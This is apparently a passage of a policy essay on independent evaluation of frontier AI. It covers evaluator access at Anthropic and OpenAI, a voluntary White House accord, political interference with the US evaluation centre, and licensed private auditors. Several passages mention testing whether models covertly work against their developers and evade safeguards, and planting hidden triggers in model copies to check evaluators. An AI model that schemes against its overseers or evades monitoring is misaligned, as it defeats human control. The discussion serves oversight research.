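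Back-checks are the hardest part of the experiment to copy in AI evaluation. Two competent people who measure pollution from the same chimney should get similar readings, but equally competent teams may get very different scores from the same AI model because one tried harder to draw out its abilities. So a second test that finds more than the first doesn't prove that the first team was dishonest or even careless.

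One alternative comes from theoretical work by the economist David Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues mention. Whoever hires an inspector can secretly change what the inspector is supposed to monitor, then see whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, a supervisor could train a hidden trigger or a dangerous skill into a copy of a model and give it to an evaluator who doesn't know whether the copy has been altered. An evaluator who misses too many of these planted faults is of little use, even if honest. The test can also check honesty, but only if the evaluator can't distinguish a planted fault from a real one that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. That probably requires the developer to cooperate without knowing in advance which evaluations contain planted faults.

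### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

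Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, and they were more generous than those reports had suggested. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

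Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic's scheme has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they can dispute. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. This may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means that Anthropic decides whether an evaluator whose publications it must approve moves to a higher tier.

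Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. The embedded team works separately from METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. Anthropic compares the team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

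METR's report of 5 November, from an earlier and separate project, gives some idea of how redaction works in practice. METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR was able to publish this awkward finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for slower progress. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

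The argument about helping others go faster has some force, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. Readers can't judge whether this argument justifies every redaction, and the right to dispute redactions matters most in cases like this. METR can tell the public that a cut was excessive, but nobody outside the two organisations can order Anthropic to restore the text.

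### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements that give four organisations much less access than that. Each organisation has its own task and terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes in detail.

Apollo Research has the most elaborate agreement. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

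Conversations with staff are more restricted. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation requirement keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report, but an employee with bad news has good reason to be cautious about speaking to Apollo.

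METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can choose its priorities and methods within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor the models, depends on further agreement about its scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its role looks more like consulting than an outside check, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

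Critics have focused on how little the assessors can discover on their own. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Thezvi adds that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

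OpenAI admitted these groups voluntarily, and Apollo's question is among the most important one could ask about a model. But an assessor can answer only the question in its agreement, and OpenAI has to approve that question. A report that finds no problem in one training run gives little information about other runs.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls work as intended. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

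The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. The National Law Review observes that the accord doesn't define an independent auditor, set qualifications or require anyone to publish the results. The accord also doesn't provide for the government to choose or approve auditors.

On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed on dates. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

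A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a small, undemanding audit. OpenAI already says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A bad result would go to the company's own board committee. In Gujarat, the plants cut their pollution because accurate reports went to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down, and the accord has no such regulator.

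| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI | No government appointment, so the company |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment, offices and access | METR's donors for METR; OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and compute | The company hires the auditor |
| Who sets the scope | METR, within broad access to Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each assessor by agreement | Left to each company, apart from the general aim of checking its controls |
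| Who redacts | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR may object publicly | OpenAI may request cuts; Apollo may explain their effect | No rule |
| Who publishes | METR, with no veto by Anthropic | The assessors, with different limits for each | No duty to publish; reports go to a board committee |

### Paying, assigning and protecting evaluators

Anthropic's terms with METR are much better than the accord requires, which shows that a company can choose to give an evaluator a lot of freedom. METR has asked developers to go further and allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Each of these would make a report more informative. A developer that grants them voluntarily can also withdraw them, however, so several proposals try to reduce its control while keeping the evaluators private. (Government licences for evaluators are another option.)

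The simplest remedy is a pooled fund. Developers pay into it, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or compute, and the fund pays the evaluators. No developer can then punish a critical evaluator by withholding its fee, and the fund can pay enough for thorough work. Gujarat's central pool had both advantages.

A voluntary fund is vulnerable because its contributors can leave. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and one threatens to stop after receiving a damning report. The fund would lose a fifth of its income, so its managers have a reason to prefer evaluators who don't upset contributors. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it needs a law. A fund also wouldn't stop evaluators from depending on developers for access, which is METR's main source of dependence, since it already takes no fees. A flat fee without back-checks may also reward evaluators for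 doing as little as possible.

A further step would be to have a third party assign evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists has called for an independent clearinghouse for AI evaluations. In the version closest to the Gujarat experiment, a developer would notify the clearinghouse of a new model, and the clearinghouse would choose an evaluator from a list of qualified groups. The developer couldn't reject an evaluator for being too strict or hire the one with the weakest methods. The clearinghouse could also check the evaluators' work, for example by planting faults for them to find, and give more assignments to those who did well.

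In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar reform of credit ratings, an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board assign agencies to rate new securities. The final law replaced the amendment with a study. The Securities and Exchange Commission carried out the study but never adopted the scheme. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

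For AI, the difficulty is partly that few groups can test a frontier model for deception, and fewer still can also assess its knowledge of virology. A lottery among three candidates offers little protection if each hopes to work with the developer on something else. The assigned group may also be new to the developer's systems and need weeks to understand them, when it might have only a week or two.

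Security is a more serious objection. A developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to people it hadn't chosen and might not trust. Vetting evaluators, having them work on company premises and banning them from working for rivals would reduce the danger, though a ban would shrink the already small pool of evaluators. If the developer could veto an evaluator on security grounds, it might use the veto against strict evaluators, so somebody else would have to judge whether the objection was genuine. The clearinghouse would also become powerful enough to attract lobbying and political pressure.

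The third proposal is legal protection. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so an evaluator who discovers a danger may face a lawsuit for warning the public. A law could prevent companies from suing evaluators who report serious risks in good faith, or from closing their accounts, and could also protect employees who talk to evaluators. thezvi reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration.

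A broad protection could shelter people who leak trade secrets, or who claim to be doing research while they extract instructions for a weapon. Lawmakers could limit it to vetted evaluators and let them take sensitive findings to a designated official before going public. That would leave little protection for independent researchers, who sometimes find what vetted teams miss. The law would also struggle to prevent the most likely form of retaliation, not hiring the evaluator again. The developer can say it wanted different expertise, and the evaluator would find that very hard to disprove. To remove that threat, the law would have to give some evaluators a right of access even if the developer objected, and a public authority would have to decide which ones.

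## Public choice arguments against a government evaluator

Public choice starts from the observation that the people who run a public authority also have careers, budgets and political superiors to think about. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assumed that people pursue their own aims in politics much as they do in markets, and asked what rules for collective decisions such people would accept. Letting a few people decide for everybody can leave the others with decisions that harm them, but if everybody has to agree, the bargaining may never end. Handing a decision to an expert agency avoids much of the bargaining, but many people then bear the results of a choice they had no part in.

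George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mostly works to their benefit. His tests included the weight limits that American states set for trucks and the licensing of occupations. When a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of another organised group, economists call it *regulatory capture*.

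Capture is easiest when a few people have a lot at stake and many people each have a little. Suppose a rule would delay every new frontier model by a month so that evaluators can test it. Five developers would lose $100 million each, and 250 million adults would each gain $4 in harm avoided. The rule is worth having because the total gain of $1 billion is twice the loss. But each developer would pay up to $100 million to stop it, and hardly any of the adults would spend an afternoon supporting it for a $4 gain.

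The same imbalance can produce a bad rule. If a restriction on AI earns 200,000 professionals an extra $5,000 each and costs 200 million users $10 each, society loses $1 billion overall, but the professionals will be the ones who attend the hearing.

In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's (1991) model, an agency can do a firm a favour only if it knows something that the politicians who oversee it don't, because otherwise the politicians would notice. For an evaluator, the obvious favour is to leave a bad result out of a report.

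### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, applies this reasoning to AI. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center and other think tanks, argues against putting a single government regulator in charge of frontier developers. With one addition, which concerns political interference, the argument has four premises:

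1. Developers know more than the regulator, so they will end up shaping its rules.
2. Other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens will lobby the same body.
3. Politicians will give the regulator too little money or divert it from its work.
4. A regulator with a monopoly has no rival to expose its mistakes.

Firms can capture a regulator without bribing anybody. Officials who deal with a company's engineers every week, on risks that are hard to measure, will tend to adopt the engineers' view. Ball doesn't think this is the main danger, because technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors. By contrast, R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the leading AI companies for help with the rules, and that the resulting safeguards also protect those companies from competition.

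Ball is more worried about the influence of organizations that AI may compete with. Schools, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies have some of the most powerful lobbies in American politics, and a regulator with authority over all frontier AI would give them a single place to ask for protection. They might, for example, seek a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work, and Ball cites a Nevada bill along these lines. Ball accepts that these groups are entitled to make their case, but thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open, and that a technical agency would let legislators avoid doing so.

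Ball cites the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips that began in October 2022, as an example of an underfunded agency. Although both parties support the controls, Ball says the bureau lacks the funds to do the job, uses outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut. A public AI regulator might have the same problems, whereas donors are keen to fund private bodies.

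Ball also asks why Americans, who value competition almost everywhere else, assume that regulation has to be a monopoly. Private bodies might adopt new technology faster than an agency. Developers might trust them more with commercial secrets, because information that one government office holds can reach another that is investigating the company. Ball proposes that several private bodies compete under government licence.

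The argument relies little on the common complaint that governments can't hire AI experts. Ball mentions rigid pay scales and slow recruitment but concedes that, by most accounts, the American and British AI institutes had hired able people who put up with both.

Ball argues against a body that sets and enforces rules. CAISI and AISI test models and give advice, so parts of the argument apply less well to them. A lawyers' association, for example, has little to gain from lobbying an office that can't forbid anything. But a developer can still gain from a favorable report, and politicians can cut an evaluator's budget as easily as a regulator's.

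### CAISSI in 2026

The Biden administration founded CAISSI as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI early in President Trump's second term, and it took its present name in the autumn of 2026. It had trouble publishing even before 2026. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that Commerce Department leaders then went months without deciding what to do with the results.

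Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, but the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

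The centre continued testing, and in early May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, adds that the agreements allow tests in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. It had also published a study of DeepSeek V4, which Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes as the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed.

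Later that month the announcement of the three agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, says White House officials ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to let the government test advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners.

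Cairncross and other officials then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues saw this as an attempt by Cairncross to gain control of model testing, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give work the centre was already doing to a new group. A White House national security memo from the same week as the order listed security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre.

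Also in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

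CAISSI is part of the department that imposed these controls, and it seems to have tested one of the models a few days earlier. But according to Transformer, its results had little influence on the decision. The decision resulted from a contest among people close to the president, including the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that Fall later held talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access.

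The order to stop publishing had exceptions. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and on 23 July it and AISI released one of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both reports compare the Chinese models with American ones, but neither assesses a new American model. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to Lutnick that the centre's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda.

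Fall resigned between those two releases, after three months, and the administration gave no reason. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme in which federal agencies coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The participants included the Commerce Department but not the centre. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, became acting director.

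In August, five Democratic senators told the administration that its way of restricting models was "ad hoc and unpredictable". It finished its voluntary testing framework that month, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the administration still hadn't released the text.

In October, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had lacked a permanent director since July.

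Technical work continued throughout. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

### Funding and the comparison with Britain

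Reports differ on how far CAISI's budget falls short of AISI's. The $10 million a year that AP reported in November is the money from Congress, and is about one-eighth of AISI's budget. In July, Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and said that AISI had almost six times as much. Transformer's figure also includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI receives over two years. Both ratios imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80–90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

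Several members of Congress have tried to narrow the gap. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would have authorised $100 million. In June, lawmakers tried to bring a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, closer to that figure, but a House procedural rule bars bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill therefore authorises $20 million, the maximum allowed.

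Like CAISI, AISI is public, has no direct regulatory powers and relies on voluntary agreements, which are the features that matter most to Ball's argument. Yet it has kept publishing, mostly about American models, and its reports have included unwelcome news. In May 2026 it said that the length of cyberattack tasks that models could complete on their own had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Two new models had since exceeded even the faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI also admitted that its test could no longer measure the best models well, because they were completing nearly all of the longest tasks.

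AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The tested model ran without its safeguards against hacking, and the simulation isn't a perfect copy of a live network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to urge companies to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

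OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. This is only a rough measure of quality, since some of CAISI's work is classified and companies choose what to credit, but it fits the difference in the two institutes' money and staff.

Distance from politicians does not explain AISI's record. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In February 2025, ministers changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. But the British government has not stopped it from publishing or dismissed its director after four days.

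Britain may also be an easier place to run a public evaluator. Most of the companies that a harsh AISI report would embarrass are American, so such a report does less harm to British firms and politicians. AISI shows that a public evaluator can be well funded and open, but not that the same design would survive in the United States, where most of the developers are.

### Industry capture and political control

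CAISI's experience in 2026 fits the prediction about politicians much better than the one about industry. Within about three months, the White House removed a director, had an announcement taken down and restricted what the centre could publish. Congress underfunded it despite support in both parties, much as Ball says happened with the export control bureau. Ball's paper discusses neglect more than interference, but interference did more damage in 2026, because an underfunded evaluator can still publish what it finds.

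Public choice can also explain who interfered. The struggle over the centre was largely between officials, who have their own reasons to want control of an important subject. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith, and Cairncross may sincerely have believed that security agencies would handle dangerous models better.

There is some evidence of industry influence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the centre, calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in government and lists guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology among its duties. An evaluator with those duties has a reason to avoid findings that would help foreign regulators. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it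 up in 1974. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISSI out of the Commerce Department for this reason, perhaps to the Department of Energy.

But the developers didn't behave as a simple theory of capture would predict. OpenAI asked for the centre to have more money and responsibilities just as the White House was restraining it. OpenAI may have wanted a credible test of its models, and may also have preferred a civilian office it knew well to security officials who might hold up its releases. The export controls took a leading developer's best products off the market. Critics told AP they feared the centre would soften findings to please the industry, but the article gives no example.

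The dismissal of Burns is hard to classify. Someone worried about capture might well object to a former Anthropic researcher testing Anthropic's models. A general rule could address that concern, for instance by barring new staff from testing their former employer's models for two years. It would also apply to Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who used to work at OpenAI. The White House applied no such rule to Burns, and its quarrel with Anthropic makes a political motive more plausible.

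There is no evidence from 2026 that doctors, lawyers or teachers lobbied CAISI. This is weak evidence against Ball's prediction, because the centre can't restrict AI products and so has nothing to offer these professions. The prediction would become relevant if Congress gave the centre power to block models.

Monopoly was less of a problem than Ball's argument implies, because CAISI had rivals. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. AISI tested GLM-5.2 with its own tasks and reached the same conclusion for short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.5. Anyone who suspected CAISI of exaggerating or playing down Chinese progress could compare the two assessments. METR's estimate for software engineering, a doubling every 4.2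 months, provided a similar rough check on AISI's trend for hacking.

These checks work only if evaluators have access to the models and publish their reports so that others can compare them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint project, which saves effort but removes the independent second opinion. Read literally, the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also cut off AISI's British staff, so the American government can stop the foreign evaluator from testing a model as well as silence its own evaluator.

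Capture and political control call for different remedies. To limit capture, a government can restrict staff moves between the evaluator and the companies, publish records of meetings and have another organization repeat a sample of tests. Political control calls for protection from dismissal and duties that a minister can't waive. These remedies can conflict. An evaluator protected from politicians will spend most of its time with the companies and may come to share their views. Close supervision by the president gives the evaluator a powerful ally against a developer, but it also draws the evaluator into the president's disputes.

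The two failures can also occur together. A company that can't influence the evaluator may persuade the politicians who oversee it. Business leaders were among the people the president listened to when the administration decided about Mythos and Fable, and a more independent CAISSI wouldn't have changed that.

### Whether private or insulated bodies would do better

Private evaluators can also be captured, as the audits in Gujarat showed. Ball says that lobbying will distort AI regulation whatever form it takes, and that competition among private bodies is an imperfect remedy. The public choice argument therefore can't rule out public evaluators by itself. It has to be weighed by comparing private evaluators' fear of losing clients with public evaluators' fear of pressure from the White House, and there are examples of both from 2026.

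A deeper reply is that some of what happened at CAISSI was legitimate. Voters elect a president to direct the executive branch, including the centre's unelected scientists. AP quotes critics of the new reporting line but says others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Deciding whether to keep a powerful model from foreigners involves trade, diplomacy and war as well as test scores. On this view, politicians were right to make the decision and use CAISSI only as a source of information.

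This reply works for decisions about what to test and how to act on the results, but less well for decisions about what the results are or whether to publish them. Governments already make this distinction with economic statistics. A president may respond to unemployment with any lawful policy but isn't supposed to change the reported unemployment rate. By the same standard, the White House could properly overrule CAISI on the export controls or direct it to study Chinese models. Withholding its assessments from the public is harder to defend unless the contents are dangerous, because voters then can't judge whether the decision was reasonable.

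Four safeguards might protect this distinction. The table estimates what each would have done about the centre's main troubles in 2026.

| Safeguard | Dismissal of Burns | Halt to publishing | Small part in the export controls | Low budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with protection from dismissal | Might have prevented it | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Duty to publish | No effect | Might have prevented most of it | Would have shown what the tests found | No effect |
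| Compulsory fees from developers | No effect | No effect | No effect | Could have solved it |
| Existence guaranteed by statute | Little effect | Little effect | Depends on whether officials must consult the centre | Little effect |

A fixed term gives an official little protection if the president can still end it early. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed the incumbent in August 2025, within hours of a weak jobs report. Congress could limit dismissal to cases of misconduct, but the Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the single heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021. The protection might be easier to defend in court for a lower official such as CAISI's director. Even then, the law can't stop a director from resigning under pressure, and it isn't publicly known whether Fall did.

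A duty to publish would have been the most useful of the four in 2026, if Congress had worded it tightly. The administration's AI Action Plan already told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship, but only "as appropriate", which left officials free to stop. Freedom of information law hasn't made up for this. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House withheld key documents in November despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

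Some results have to stay secret, so a workable rule might require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within 30 days, allow it to omit operational details, and require it to send the full version to committees in both chambers of Congress. The rule could also require the centre to publish the number of assessments it was withholding. Officials could still abuse the exception, but members of both parties would be able to see when they did.

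Fees would solve the funding problem at little cost to developers. To match a British budget of $80 million, CAISI would need another $70 million a year, or $14 million from each of five developers. Each developer's share would equal 0.2% of the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus. The danger is that the centre would depend on the developers it tests instead of on appropriations. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and Congress has to renew the system every five years, which gives the companies regular opportunities to bargain over how quickly the agency reviews their products. AI developers would have less leverage if the law fixed the levy and didn't link it to the outcome or speed of a test. But the levy would protect the centre only if Congress let it spend the money without a new appropriation each year.

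A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, and that security might help it recruit. Obernolte has called for a statute, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would provide one. But the export control bureau has clear legal duties and still lacks money. Under the bill, CAISSI would mostly continue its current work, and no official would have to read its findings. The export controls would have turned out differently only under a stronger law that required the Commerce Department to obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model and to explain publicly any decision that went against it.

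## Licensed private evaluators under public supervision

Governments can license private evaluators as a compromise between doing the testing themselves and letting AI companies choose their own testers. A public authority decides what an evaluation must establish, for instance that a model gives amateurs no real help in making a biological weapon. Private evaluators design the tests and compete for the work, and the authority can withdraw the licence of any that test badly. Supporters hope to get the private sector's staff and inventiveness without letting AI companies define what counts as safe.

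### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough, while industry standards bodies have more of the technical knowledge but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.

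Under their proposal, the government sets an outcome, licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it, and requires every company in the field to buy the services of one. Besides testing, these regulators can write rules for their clients, monitor them and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. A company may choose its regulator and switch to another.

Hadfield and Clark describe how this might work for biological weapons. The government announces when it will start licensing testing firms and when developers must have a contract with one. Nobody has a good numerical measure of the risk yet, so a group of experts judges applicants against a general principle: their tests must justify high confidence that even the strongest known attacks can't make the model useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. The experts re-examine the licensed firms often at first, and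 make the principle more specific as they learn.

If a private regulator is lax, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. The government detects laxity by checking results itself, for instance by trying to break into systems that the regulator has passed. The threat is credible only if clients can move to another regulator, so Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share and keeping the cost of switching low.

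They also expect private regulators to work across borders. One regulator might hold licences from Canada and Japan, and a company that satisfied that regulator could sell in both countries. Each country could still set its own requirements and refuse a licence to a regulator whose methods it distrusted. This arrangement could spare companies some duplicate testing without governments first agreeing on common rules.

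### Ball's opt-in certification

Ball's proposal takes much from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. A commission licenses private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry. The commission's members include the heads of relevant agencies and people appointed by Congress and the president. Each licensed body publishes its own standards, audits its clients once a year, and can withdraw certification from a developer that breaks the standards.

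A certified developer is protected from some lawsuits. If a criminal uses a certified model to write software that empties a stranger's bank account, the victim can sue the criminal but can't claim damages from the developer. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also stays liable for harm from its own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over a breach that happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

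Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody expects a phone company to compensate victims of telephone fraud, and people can use intelligence for a far wider range of things. Ball also argues that without some protection, a judge and jury with no expertise could set the safety standard for the whole industry in a single case.

This protection deprives victims of the defendant most able to pay and removes one reason for developers to do more than their certifier asks. As weaker alternatives, Ball suggests covering only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

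The scheme attracts developers only if they fear lawsuits. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost $5 million a year won't spend $8 million a year on certification. A developer with weak safeguards may expect to pay $50 million, so it has more reason to join. Its participation is useful if certification forces it to improve, but harmful if it can find a lenient certifier.

Ball proposes a collective penalty to discourage lenient certification. If the commission revokes a private body's licence for negligence, every developer that body has certified loses its legal protection, including those that caused no harm. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency.

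### Graded audits

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how much confidence an audit justifies than on the market. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) and want every audit report to state which level the audit reached.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and limited documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–600,000 |
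| AAL-2 | Several months or more; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Careless practice and selective reporting | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

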